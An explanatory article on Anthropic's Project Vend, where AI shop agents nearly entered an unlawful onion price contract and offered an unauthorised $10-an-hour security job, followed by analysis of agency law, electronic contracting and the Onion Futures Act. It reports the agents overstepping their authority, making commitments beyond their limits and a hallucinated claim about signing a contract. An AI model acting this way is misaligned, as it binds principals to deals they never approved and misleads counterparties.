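# Unauthorised commitments by AI agents: contracts and job offers beyond an agent's authority

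## The onion contract and the security job: what happened

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions such as sending messages, placing orders or using websites. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the outside person or business it deals with is the counterparty. An agent that buys supplies or haggles with customers has to make commitments, which are promises, offers, acceptances or orders that a counterparty could hold the principal to. A commitment is unauthorised if the principal never gave the agent authority to make it.

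In 2025 two AI agents at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, prepared to enter a contract on the future price of onions. One agent ran a snack shop in the company's offices and the other supervised it. A member of staff then told them that US law forbids such contracts. The shop agent also offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, though it had no authority to employ anyone. The agents dropped both plans when staff objected, and Anthropic reported no signed contract, no payment and no hire. The main source for both incidents is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a post of 18 December on the second phase of the shop experiment.

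### The shop and its agents

Project Vend tested whether a language model could run a real business over weeks. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, had already built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models manage a vending machine. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, the company's founders recalled that they wanted to try the same thing with real customers and pitched the idea to Anthropic, which gave them space in its San Francisco office.

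Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an earlier post from June 2025, describes the first shop, which consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius, and the shop lost money. Claudius's instructions, which began "You are the owner of a vending machine", were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It could search the web, keep notes, change the checkout prices and talk to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. It could also ask Andon Labs to do physical work, such as restocking, for an hourly fee. Its email tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs stood in for the wholesalers without telling the model.

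For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the model, first to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. They also updated the instructions and gave Claudius better tools: software for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, an inventory list showing what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to create payment links so it could collect customers' money before ordering. The business, which Claudius named "Vendings and Stuff", spread to New York and London. Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against people who might try to trick the agent.

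Claudius also got a boss. Seymour Cash, a second agent built on the same underlying model, had the title of chief executive. It set sales targets and discussed strategy with Claudius in a Slack channel for the two agents. One of its messages to Claudius laid down the rule "All financial decisions require CEO approval." (A third agent, Clothius, made T-shirts and other merchandise and has no part in what follows.)

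*When AI Runs a Vending Business*, Learning Library's transcript of Anthropic's own video about the project, describes an ordinary sale. An employee asks Claudius on Slack for Swedish candy. Claudius searches for it, emails wholesalers about prices and gives the employee a quote. If the employee agrees, Claudius orders the candy. Andon Labs then picks up the delivery and loads the machine, and Claudius messages the employee to come and pay.

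Claudius could not pay for anything it "ordered", because Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that the agent would always have to check with a human before a purchase. Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that it still required a person for the final purchasing step. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* also reports that people reviewed Claudius's purchase requests. Joanna Stern, who wrote The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), hosted a trial of the shop in her newsroom. She had to approve each purchase in the first version, but in the second Claudius could place individual orders of up to $80 without approval. By the time of the Latent Space interview, the agents could buy from Amazon by operating the website themselves.

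In Anthropic's offices, then, the agent could move money only through a person, but it could message customers directly. Andon Labs described monitoring the Slack conversations by hand and with other language models, but described no step at which a person approved a message before it was sent. Both incidents took place on Slack, where Claudius could make a promise to a customer by typing it.

### The onion contract

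A product engineer asked whether Claudius would agree to a deal for "a large amount of onions" in January at a price fixed in advance. This looks like a forward contract, a private agreement to deliver goods later at a price fixed now. It was also fairly close to the shop's normal trade, because Claudius had been taking pre-orders for special items since the first phase and routinely quoted prices for things it did not yet have.

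Seymour Cash approved enthusiastically but set out different terms. It listed two wholesalers, one selling in bulk at $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and a family-owned one that priced by quotation, and chose $0.65, the middle of the first supplier's range, as the price to lock in. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the shop would supply none. Cash calculated a baseline of $260 for 400 pounds. If the onions cost more than that, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop.

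The arithmetic is simple enough to write down. If P is the January price per pound in dollars, the shop owes the engineer

400 × (P − 0.65)

and a negative result means that the engineer owes the shop. At $0.80 a pound the shop pays $60. At $0.50 the engineer pays $60. Either way the onions end up costing the engineer $260, so the terms do deliver the fixed price that the engineer had asked for.

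For the shop, the terms amounted to a bet on the price of onions. It would hold no stock that gained value when the price rose, and it would charge no fee for taking the risk. The most it could win was $260, and only if onions became free, while its possible loss had no limit. At $2 a pound, it would owe $540. For comparison, Cash had congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75. In the message requiring its approval for financial decisions, Cash had also ruled out any pricing below a 50% margin, and the onion terms had no margin.

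In a cash-settled contract like this one, the parties pay the difference in price instead of delivering goods. Cash introduced this form of settlement without the engineer asking for it, and it is relevant to whether the deal was legal.

According to Anthropic, neither agent saw any issue and both were "all set to go ahead". But the terms were not final. Cash said the next step was to get exact quotes from both suppliers to set a precise price, and Anthropic did not report that the engineer ever accepted. Cash also suggested that the same model could work for other bulk goods.

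Then another staff member told the agents that the contract would violate the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 federal law. Cash cancelled the plan, apologised for "the initial overreach" and promised to stick to legal bulk sourcing.

The deal stopped because an employee knew about an obscure statute and spoke up. The missing payment interface did not stop it, because on Cash's terms the shop had nothing to buy and no money would have changed hands until January, when one side would have owed the other the difference. A person checking purchases would have seen the deal only when the bill arrived, after the shop had made its promise and the price had moved.

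### The security job

The other incident started when a member of Anthropic's Education team claimed to have seen several people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius first asked which items they had taken, so that it could message them and demand payment. But nobody had identified them, and Claudius had no way of tracing them.

Claudius then asked the employee who had reported the thefts to become, in effect, its security officer. It began negotiating pay and offered $10 an hour, which Anthropic noted was substantially below California's minimum wage. When another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire people, it backed off, saying "This would need CEO approval anyway".

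The CEO Claudius deferred to was Seymour Cash, another AI agent, and Anthropic gave no sign that Cash had any more power to hire people than Claudius had. If Cash's rule about financial decisions was in force at the time, it applied before Claudius named a wage, but in Anthropic's account Claudius mentioned the need for approval only after a bystander objected. An employee who accepted the $10 immediately might never have learned that the offer needed approval.

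Claudius did have one proper way to pay for labour, which was to hire people from Andon Labs by the hour. Its first-phase instructions gave the hourly fee for having them restock or inspect the machine, and Andon Labs still offered such help for a fee in August 2025. Hiring someone as the shop's own security officer was different, and the only person Anthropic reported as commenting on it said that Claudius could not do it.

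Like the onion contract, the security job did not get past discussion. Claudius made an offer and opened a negotiation, but Anthropic did not report that anyone accepted the job, worked a shift or was paid.

### How much weight the account can bear

Anthropic described the agents as ready to go ahead with the onion contract, but did not say they had entered into it. Retellings have gone further, such as The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, in which an employee convinces the AI "to enter into a futures contract for onions". A futures contract is usually a standardised agreement for later delivery that people trade on an exchange, whereas Cash had sketched private terms with one engineer.

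Anthropic's account also needs some care, because it describes an experiment on the company's own product, which the company called a "free-form" experiment, and tells only stories picked out of many. Anthropic reproduced Cash's message with the onion terms but only fragments of the rest. It gave no dates for the two incidents, but both involve a chief executive, so they must have happened after Cash's arrival. Andon Labs was already describing a deployment with a CEO agent in August 2025. Anthropic also did not say whether Sonnet 4.0 or Sonnet 4.5 was running at the time.

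The customers, Anthropic's own staff, were trying to make the agents misbehave, partly for fun and partly as red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. At the AI companies and similar firms where it had installed machines, Andon Labs counted several such attempts on most days at every site, and it conceded that this might make the tests less realistic. Anthropic did not say whether the engineer really wanted onions or whether anyone had really stolen from the fridge. The agents may also have been easier to mislead than a commercial product. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team behind the project, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones Claude's users get.

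For these reasons, the two stories don't show how often an agent in ordinary use would overstep its authority. They also come from 2025 models. The founders of Andon Labs told Latent Space in 2026 that with a newer Sonnet model the two agents divided their work better and Claudius was less likely to quote prices that were too low. But the two cases are enough to show that capable agents can produce specific terms for a deal they should not be offering, even with a supervisor above them and a person guarding the money.

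An agent's own messages are also weak evidence of what it has done. During the first phase, Claudius claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family the Simpsons, to sign a contract with Andon Labs. Anthropic reported this as a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Cash's message that it had researched two onion suppliers was likewise not enough on its own to show that it had.

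### Authorised, lawful, binding

To judge whether Claudius was authorised, one has to know who its principal was, and this is a little unclear in Project Vend. The instructions called Claudius the owner, but it was plainly running the shop for somebody else. Andon Labs ran the operations and placed the orders, Anthropic supplied the model and the premises, and the two designed the experiment together. Either or both could have set limits on what Claudius might agree to. The part of the first-phase instructions that Anthropic published covers stocking products and buying from wholesalers but does not mention hiring staff. Anthropic did not publish the updated instructions for the second phase. For the job offer, the colleague at least said flatly that Claudius had no authority to make it. For the onion contract, Anthropic reported only a legal objection, not one about authority. Seymour Cash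 had approved the contract, but that approval counts only if the principal had given Cash the power to approve such deals.

Whether the deal was lawful is separate from whether Claudius had the authority to make it. If a manager at Anthropic had authorised Claudius to hire a security officer, a wage below the legal minimum would still have been illegal. Raising the wage to a legal level would not have given Claudius the authority to offer it.

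The counterparties in both deals were Anthropic employees, who knew they were dealing with an experiment and had colleagues who could tell them what the agent could not do. An outside onion buyer or job applicant would see a message from the shop's own agent stating a quantity and price or an hourly rate, without knowing the agent's instructions. The law of agency, which governs when one party's words and acts commit another, would determine whether the buyer or applicant could hold the business to the offer.

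## Authority, and when a promise made without it still binds

An agent's promise binds the principal if the principal gave the agent authority to make it. It can also bind a principal who gave no such authority but led the counterparty to believe they had, or who accepted the deal afterwards. Courts developed these rules for human agents such as employees, brokers and auctioneers. In the United States the usual reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law by a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. American courts often follow it, although it is not a statute.

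### Actual authority

An agent has actual authority to bind the principal when it reasonably believes, given what the principal has said and done, that it has that power. Under the Institute's definition, the agent must hold that belief "at the time of taking action", and the belief must accord with "the principal's manifestations to the agent". Manifestations include instructions, job titles and a habit of paying for a certain kind of order without complaint. An employee who sincerely but unreasonably believes she may sell the company van has no actual authority to sell it.

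Authority is express when the principal spelled out the act, and implied when the act goes with something the principal spelled out. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, quotes the Restatement's rule that authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". For example, someone asked to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, and an auctioneer may accept bids.

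An agent authorised to make a deal may lack authority to agree to one of its terms. In one of the text's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books, so Adam may sign a purchase agreement. But the seller is Paul's old school bully, who adds a clause sending any claims over the bullying to arbitration, and Adam has no authority to sign that agreement. The point comes from a 2018 case, Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina, in which the court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer lacked authority to sign an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form.

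An agent's authority does not depend on what it is technically able to do. In Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), a law firm's analysis, a user asks an AI tool for running shoes under $100 and the tool buys a pair from the UK for £250. The tool was able to place the order, and the purchase was legal, but the tool had no authority to make it. Claudius was in the opposite position with ordinary stock, because it had authority to buy snacks from wholesalers but could not pay for them.

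The first-phase instructions give some guidance on the onion contract, assuming similar ones still applied in the second phase. Anthropic told the agent that it could stock unusual items as well as snacks, so finding onions for a customer and selling them at a margin was arguably within its authority. Anthropic also told it that the machine held about 10 products per slot and the inventory about 30 of each, and that its orders should not be "excessively larger". Four hundred pounds of onions would have strained that limit. But on Seymour Cash's terms the shop ordered no onions and promised only to pay the difference in price, and a cap on order size does not cover such a promise. The better reason to think the agents lacked authority is that Claudius's task was to make money by stocking products, which does not include betting on the price of onions.

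### The "owner" argument

The job offer is harder, because the first-phase instructions opened by telling the agent that it was the owner of a vending machine, and owners hire people. Someone defending Claudius could argue like this:

1. The principal told the agent that it owned the vending machine and that its task was to make a profit.
2. An agent may do what is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as it reasonably understands them.
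3. Theft cuts into profit, and a guard could reduce theft.
4. Shop owners hire staff, including guards, without asking anyone's permission, so a reasonable person in the position of "owner" would take hiring to be part of the job.
5. Nothing in the published instructions forbids hiring.
6. So Claudius had implied authority to hire a guard.

Premise 1 is accurate for the first phase, and premise 2 is the Restatement's rule. Premise 5 is true but adds little, because authority comes from what the principal has conveyed, and an absence of prohibitions conveys very little. Most of the disagreement is over premises 3 and 4.

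Premise 4 implies too much if "owner" is literal. A real owner is the principal, so he needs no authority from anyone and could sell the machine, or close the shop and keep the money. Nobody at Anthropic or Andon Labs can have meant that, and a reasonable reader of the instructions would have noticed, because the same text described the reader as "a digital agent" and gave it an opening balance. Under the Restatement, a principal's words mean what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take them to mean in context, and here "owner" looks like a role for the model to play.

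The rest of the instructions narrow the role to stocking products and let the agent hire Andon Labs by the hour for physical work. Claudius's defender can fairly argue that the hiring provision shows the principal expected the agent to spend money on labour, and that restocking and inspecting a machine are different from guarding it. But the instructions also told the agent that it could ask Andon Labs questions for free, and a reasonable agent that was unsure whether it could take on a new kind of worker would have asked.

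The arithmetic makes Premise 3 look weak. Cash congratulated Claudius on $408.75 of revenue and called it 208% of target, which implies a daily target of about $197. At the 50% margin Cash demanded, $197 of sales leaves about $98 after the cost of the goods. A guard at $10 an hour costs $80 for an eight-hour day. The thefts would have had to be very large to justify that expense, and nobody had established what the thieves took.

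Timing is also a problem, because the job offer came after Anthropic had updated the instructions, and the "owner" line may no longer have been there. Under the Restatement, an agent must follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal". Cash was not a legal person, but Anthropic had made it Claudius's manager, and a reasonable agent would have treated Cash's rule on financial decisions as a limit set by the principal. If that rule was already in force, Claudius had no authority to offer a wage without approval.

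Claudius's belated remark about CEO approval suggests that it did not believe it had the authority. It is unclear, though, how a court should apply a test of the agent's belief to a language model, since people disagree about whether such models believe anything. A court could drop the belief requirement and ask only how a reasonable person would have read the instructions. Claudius probably had no authority to hire under that test. A business would find it much harder to argue that its agent lacked authority if its only instructions were the "owner" line and a general instruction to make money.

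### Whose act it is when software makes the promise

Claudius was not an agent in the legal sense, though the technology industry calls such systems "AI agents". The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which one "manifests assent or otherwise consents" to act for the other. In a textbook on agency law, Kleinberger (2011) wrote that a computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it serves as an intermediary.

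This doesn't let a business disown what its software promises, because the law generally treats software as a tool and attributes its acts to whoever uses it. The main American text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a template for state legislation. According to Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted it, and New York has its own law on electronic signatures. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that initiates actions or responds without a person's review. Under section 14, interactions between such a program and an individual can form a contract. So can interactions between two programs, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* enacts these rules in the same wording.

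Contracts usually require that each side intended to make one. According to the drafters' official comment, "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". A shopkeeper therefore shows that intention by setting up the program and putting it to work, even if they are asleep when it makes an offer.

The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves the test for attribution to other law.

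Outside the United States, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which countries may choose to enact (UNCITRAL, 2025). It expressly covers non-deterministic systems, whose output the user cannot fully predict, so it fits language models better than the older texts do. Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened". Article 7 attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on some other procedure. A user cannot avoid this attribution merely because "the outcome was unexpected".

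Businesses that trade through software can therefore agree in advance to whom the software's actions will be attributed. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out draft standard terms, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

These texts establish that a contract is not void merely because software made it, but they are less clear about software that exceeds its instructions. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws illustrated attribution with two examples in which the actor stayed within its limits: a computer that orders goods when inventory information falls "within particular parameters", and an employee who types the employer's name on an order "pursuant to authority". The Conference assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset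 programming, although it foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically". It left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

A court could treat the agent purely as a tool. Claudius's offer of $10 an hour would then be the shop's own offer, as if a manager had typed it, and the agent's instructions would be irrelevant. UETA's prefatory note supports this view, stating that the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine" whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. Proskauer reads the Act as making the user responsible by default, but notes a difficulty when the developer and the user have different intentions, for example if the developer programs a shopping tool to favour certain merchants.

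Alternatively, a court could treat the program much like a human agent. A promise outside its instructions would then bind the business only through apparent authority or ratification. Rida (2025) writes in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* that under most European civil law, an act beyond the agent's powers is generally unenforceable against the principal unless there is apparent authority. UNCITRAL allowed for either approach. Its guide to the Model Law explains that Article 7 identifies the person behind an action, leaves the legal consequences to other rules and does not displace the law of agency.

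The two approaches differ less in their results than one might expect, because a business that is responsible for its tool can still escape some bargains that the other side should have known were wrong. Under the American doctrine of mistake, as Stern and Greenwood describe it in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a party can get out of a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake hurt it materially and it did not bear the risk. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcement must be unconscionable. Similarly, under the Model Law's optional Article 8, a counterparty may not rely on an action that the user "could not reasonably have expected" if the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The main difference is that treating the program as a tool requires the business to show why it should be released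 from the promise, while treating it like a human agent requires the counterparty to explain why she trusted it.

Stern and Greenwood also read section 10(2) of UETA as letting customers reverse a purchase that their own shopping agent got wrong. The official comment supports a narrower reading, in which the rule protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100 and gets no chance to correct it. If the electronic agent makes the error, the ordinary law of mistake applies, unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error. A business whose agent offered the wrong wage could not use section 10(2) to cancel the offer.

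If Claudius is treated as a tool, the question in Project Vend is who used it, rather than who its principal was. Under UNCITRAL's guide, the test is who has the strongest link to the action, and possible factors include who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. On those factors, a court might well pick either Andon Labs or Anthropic. Under the Restatement, two principals can also appoint one agent to act for both.

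### Apparent authority

An agent has apparent authority when a counterparty reasonably believes, because of what the principal has said or done, that the agent can bind the principal. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief and apparent authority on the counterparty's, but both beliefs must be based on the principal's words or conduct. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, warns that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". If Claudius had told an applicant that it was authorised to hire her, that statement alone would not have created apparent authority.

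This matters for AI agents because nearly everything the counterparty reads comes from the agent. The deployer, which is the business using the agent, gives it an account, a name and perhaps a company email address, puts it on the company website, and pays for the orders it places. These are all acts of the principal. A supplier who has received payment for ten of an agent's orders has good reason to trust the eleventh, even if the agent's instructions forbid it.

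A 2026 English case, Ion Surety v. Shapoorji Pallonji Mideast, depended on evidence of this kind, though the signatory was human. According to Legal 500's *Who Can Bind Your Business?* (2026), Ion supplied a bond for the contractor on a large construction project in Barking. In return it obtained an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses, from another company in the contractor's group. An employee, Robert O'Leary, signed for that company above the title "Manager". When Ion claimed its money, the company argued that O'Leary was not a manager and had no authority to sign.

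The court found that O'Leary had actual authority, which the company's officers had delegated to him through its updated memorandum of association and a board resolution. It also found that apparent authority would have bound the company without that delegation. Ion had dealt mainly with the company's broker, and O'Leary was only one of several senior people at the company who received the correspondence. The company had allowed these dealings to continue, so Ion was not relying on O'Leary's word alone.

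The company also damaged its case by not calling O'Leary as a witness, or the two managers who had supposedly delegated authority to him, and the judge drew an inference against it. A deployer denying an AI agent's authority could not call the agent as a witness, so it would have to produce the agent's instructions and the records of its conversations. If it had kept neither, it would be in a similar position to O'Leary's employer.

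An agent that has been told it is the owner might introduce itself to outsiders as the owner. An outsider would then not know that there was a principal, so she could hardly claim that the principal had led her to believe anything. Under a separate American Law Institute rule, a hidden principal may not rely on instructions that give the agent less authority than the outsider would reasonably have assumed if she had known about the principal.

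### If an outsider had accepted the job

Suppose Claudius's shop was open to the public and a guard looking for work sent it a message. Claudius offers her $10 an hour to watch the fridge. She accepts and gives up another job. When she arrives for work, the company tells her nobody authorised the offer.

Under UETA, the exchange of messages can form a contract if both sides had agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from the circumstances. If the court treats Claudius as a tool, the guard has little to prove about authority, because the company ran the program and the program made the offer. The company would have to argue mistake, on the ground that anyone should have realised that software running a snack shop was not supposed to recruit staff.

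If the court applies agency law, she must show that Claudius had apparent authority. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, she would have to prove that the company's words or conduct caused her to believe that Claudius was its agent, that she relied on that belief to her detriment and that her reliance was reasonably justified. (The Restatement's definition of apparent authority does not mention detriment.) The company gave Claudius its account and its customers, so she can probably show that she took it for the company's agent. She relied on the offer by giving up her other job.

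She could easily lose on whether her reliance was justified. A company that lets an agent sell snacks has indicated very little about whether the agent may hire. Most people offered a job by a cashier would ask to speak to the manager. The low wage might also have been a warning, apart from any effect its illegality has on the contract. Her case would be much better if the company had published a job advertisement that sent applicants to Claudius, if Claudius's profile gave its title as manager, or if the company had already put to work someone Claudius had recruited.

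Under a fallback rule in the Restatement, a company can be liable to people who suffer a loss because they believed a deal was on its account. The rule covers cases where the company carelessly caused that belief, or had notice of it and did not take reasonable steps to correct it. Notice could be a problem for a company that monitors its agent's conversations, as Andon Labs did. If an employee had read the guard's acceptance on Friday and done nothing, the company would have difficulty claiming on Monday that it did not know.

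An earlier Restatement also recognised "inherent agency power", a catch-all under which an agent's acts could bind the principal even without actual or apparent authority. The third Restatement dropped it. The guard therefore can't simply argue that a company that profits from an unpredictable agent should bear the losses from its unexpected acts, although some people will find that argument attractive.

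Even if she won, she might not recover much, because employment in California is at will by default and the company could have ended the job as soon as it noticed. The dispute would mostly be about pay for any hours she worked, and perhaps about the job she gave up.

An Anthropic employee who accepted the same offer would have a weaker claim. She would know that the shop was an experiment, that her colleagues kept trying to trick it and that Anthropic does not hire through a vending machine. Apparent authority also ends when the counterparty can no longer reasonably believe in it, so an employee who had seen the colleague's objection could not rely on the offer afterwards. An outsider who had not seen it still could, even though the colleague had corrected Claudius. Article 8 of the Model Law, where enacted, would probably defeat the employee's claim too, because she should have known that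 the company did not expect the offer.

Some claims could survive even if the employee knew about the experiment. Anthropic let Claudius take real money for real goods, so an employee who had paid in advance for a tungsten cube, one of the shop's popular special orders, could reasonably expect to receive it. The engineer who asked about onions has a less clear claim. A fixed-price pre-order was close to what the shop normally did, but an open-ended promise to pay the difference in price was not, and an engineer at an AI company might have been expected to wonder who had approved it.

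### Ratification

A business can also bind itself afterwards by ratifying a commitment, which means accepting it even though the agent had no authority to make it. Ratification has the same effect as if the agent had had authority from the start. The business can ratify in words or through conduct, such as by keeping goods the agent ordered without authority. It generally has to know the important facts, and it has to accept the whole deal or none of it.

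If a manager at the company had seen the guard at work, learned what Claudius had offered her and paid her first week's wages, the company would probably have ratified the hire. Approval from Seymour Cash would not have ratified it unless the principal had let Cash approve hires. Similarly, if onions had fallen to $0.50 a pound in January and the shop had knowingly collected its $60 from the engineer, it would have accepted the onion contract, leaving aside whether the contract was lawful. As principal, the shop could not have waited to see the January price and then disowned the contract only if it lost money.

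Stern and Greenwood suggest that companies offering shopping agents can use ratification. If the customer can review a purchase before it becomes final and does not correct it, she has arguably adopted it. That seems right if she actually looked at it. But Proskauer expects that people who get used to an AI tool may approve transactions without careful checking, and a customer who did not notice the error could argue that she never knew what she was adopting. Stern and Greenwood describe the consequences of UETA's rules on errors as "largely untested".

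### When there is no contract: Moffatt v. Air Canada

A counterparty who cannot prove a contract may still recover money because she believed what the software told her. The best-known example is Moffatt v. Air Canada, a 2024 decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. It told him he could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

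Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that the tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone relies. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt relied on it and lost money. None of these findings concerns the chatbot's authority to promise a refund, and the tribunal did not need to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract.

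The tribunal rejected the idea that a company can blame its software. In the tribunal's view, Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as just a part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). That agrees with the view of software as a tool. But the decision carries limited weight elsewhere. Introducing the case to a mailing list for legal academics, Hedley (2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*) called it low-level and thought its analysis of the problem was superficial.

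A claim like Moffatt's would give the guard less than a contract would. She could ask for what she lost by believing Claudius, such as wages from the job she gave up, but not for the $10 an hour itself. She would also have to identify a false statement. A job offer is a promise about the future, so the false statement would have to be the implied one that Claudius could hire her. Finally, she would have to show that the company had been careless, perhaps because it let an agent with a record of giving in to customers talk to job seekers without checking what it told them.

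If a human employee had made the offer without authority, she could also have considered suing that employee. But as Proskauer notes, an AI tool is not a legal person and cannot be liable itself, so she would need a claim against a company or person behind it.

### When the government is the principal

In US federal procurement, by contrast, a supplier cannot rely on apparent authority. Anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded their authority, even if the official was unaware of its limits. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, defines an "unauthorized commitment" in section 1.602-3 as an agreement that is not binding solely because the government representative who made it lacked the authority to do so.

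The Supreme Court applied this principle harshly in Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill (1947). Farmers had insured their wheat after the agency's local representatives told them that the whole crop qualified. Most of it was on reseeded land, which the agency's regulations excluded, and when the crop failed the Court held that the government did not have to pay for that part. A supplier's main recourse is ratification, in which an official with the necessary power approves an unauthorised commitment later. Ratification is allowed only under certain conditions, including that the price is fair and that the government has already received a benefit.

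If an AI agent at a federal office ordered guards from a security company without authority, the company would have no contract to enforce unless an official with the authority to do so ratified the order. The rule protects public money by making suppliers check whom they are dealing with. A private business doesn't have this protection, but it can limit what counterparties may reasonably believe. Legal 500 advises businesses to make sure that counterparties know when a deal needs further authorisation. An AI agent's profile could, for example, state that it cannot hire anyone and that a named manager must confirm any promise about future prices. An applicant who had read that notice could not reasonably believe that Claudius had hired her. Putting the limit only in the agent's instructions would not have this effect, because she would never see them.

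## What makes a deal unlawful: onion prices and a $10 wage

A principal's approval can give an agent authority to make a deal, but it cannot make the deal lawful. Anthropic's staff objected to both of the shop's plans on legal grounds. They were right about the wage, because $10 an hour was below the legal minimum at every site where the shop operated. They were probably right about the onion contract too, but for the wrong reason, because the Onion Futures Act covers trading on exchanges, not a private deal between a shop and its customer. The terms that Seymour Cash wrote would probably have broken a different rule, which dates from 2010, but the engineer's original request broke neither law.

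### Why Congress acted in 1958

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange began trading onion futures in the mid-1940s, and by 1955 they made up a fifth of its trades. Traders could use futures to bet that the price of onions would rise or fall. To bet on a fall, a trader could take a short position, selling futures without owning any onions and hoping to buy the futures back later for less.

In the autumn of 1955 two traders, Sam Siegel and Vincent Kosuga, bought so many onions and onion futures that they controlled 99.3% of the onions available in Chicago. They threatened to flood the market unless growers bought some of their stock, and built up short positions while the growers were buying. Then they released their onions onto the market. They also sent spoiling onions out of the city to be cleaned and repacked, then shipped them back, so that other traders mistook them for new supplies. A 50-pound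 bag that cost $2.75 in August 1955 sold for 10 cents the following March, and at one point the onions were worth less than the bag. Siegel and Kosuga made millions of dollars, and many farmers went bankrupt.

Congress held hearings, and President Eisenhower signed the Onion Futures Act on 28 August 1958. The exchange sued to overturn it and lost. Economists still disagree about whether the ban made onion prices steadier or more volatile. In spring 2026 a group of University of Chicago students campaigned for its repeal, but it remains in force.

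### What the Act forbids

The Act's long title describes it as a law "to prohibit trading in onion futures on commodity exchanges". Its main provision, now section 13-1 of Title 7 of the U.S. Code, likewise forbids a contract for the sale of "onions for future delivery" only if the parties make it "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade" in the United States. Breaking the ban is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $5,000. In 2010 Congress extended the ban to contracts on film box-office receipts but kept the reference to boards of trade.

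Section 13-1 borrows its terms from the Commodity Exchange Act, the main federal law on futures. That act defines a board of trade as "any organized exchange or other trading facility". A trading facility is a place or system in which many participants can trade by accepting each other's open bids and offers, or in which an algorithm matches them. The definition excludes a system that only lets people negotiate a deal between two parties by exchanging messages. Slack, where the engineer and the agents discussed the onions, fits that description fairly well.

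Anthropic wrote that the Act "very specifically bans contracts of this nature". A lawyer defending that reading would have to show that the shop was a trading facility. That argument might work if Claudius had opened a channel where any employee could post an onion price and any other employee could accept it, but one engineer negotiating with one shop is very different.

The limit to exchanges also fits the history. To move the market, Siegel and Kosuga needed standard contracts, a public price and many other traders who would react to it. A promise to one colleague about 400 pounds of onions could not have had that effect.

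### Delivered onions and exchange-traded futures

If the shop had agreed to supply the onions at a fixed price, as the engineer asked, the deal would have been a lawful forward contract, which is an ordinary way to sell a crop before harvest. The Onion Futures Act would not have applied, because the parties were not dealing on an exchange. An ordinary forward contract is also not a futures contract, because the definition of future delivery excludes the sale of a "cash commodity for deferred shipment or delivery".

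The other risk is that a court might treat the deal as a swap. Swaps are a broad class of contracts in which the parties typically exchange payments that depend on a price or rate. *Searching for Swap Regulation Relief under Dodd-Frank* (2012), a note by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that commodity swaps are regulated whether or not anyone delivers the goods, but that sales with deferred delivery can be excluded. The exclusion applies only if the parties intend physical settlement, meaning that the seller will hand over the goods.

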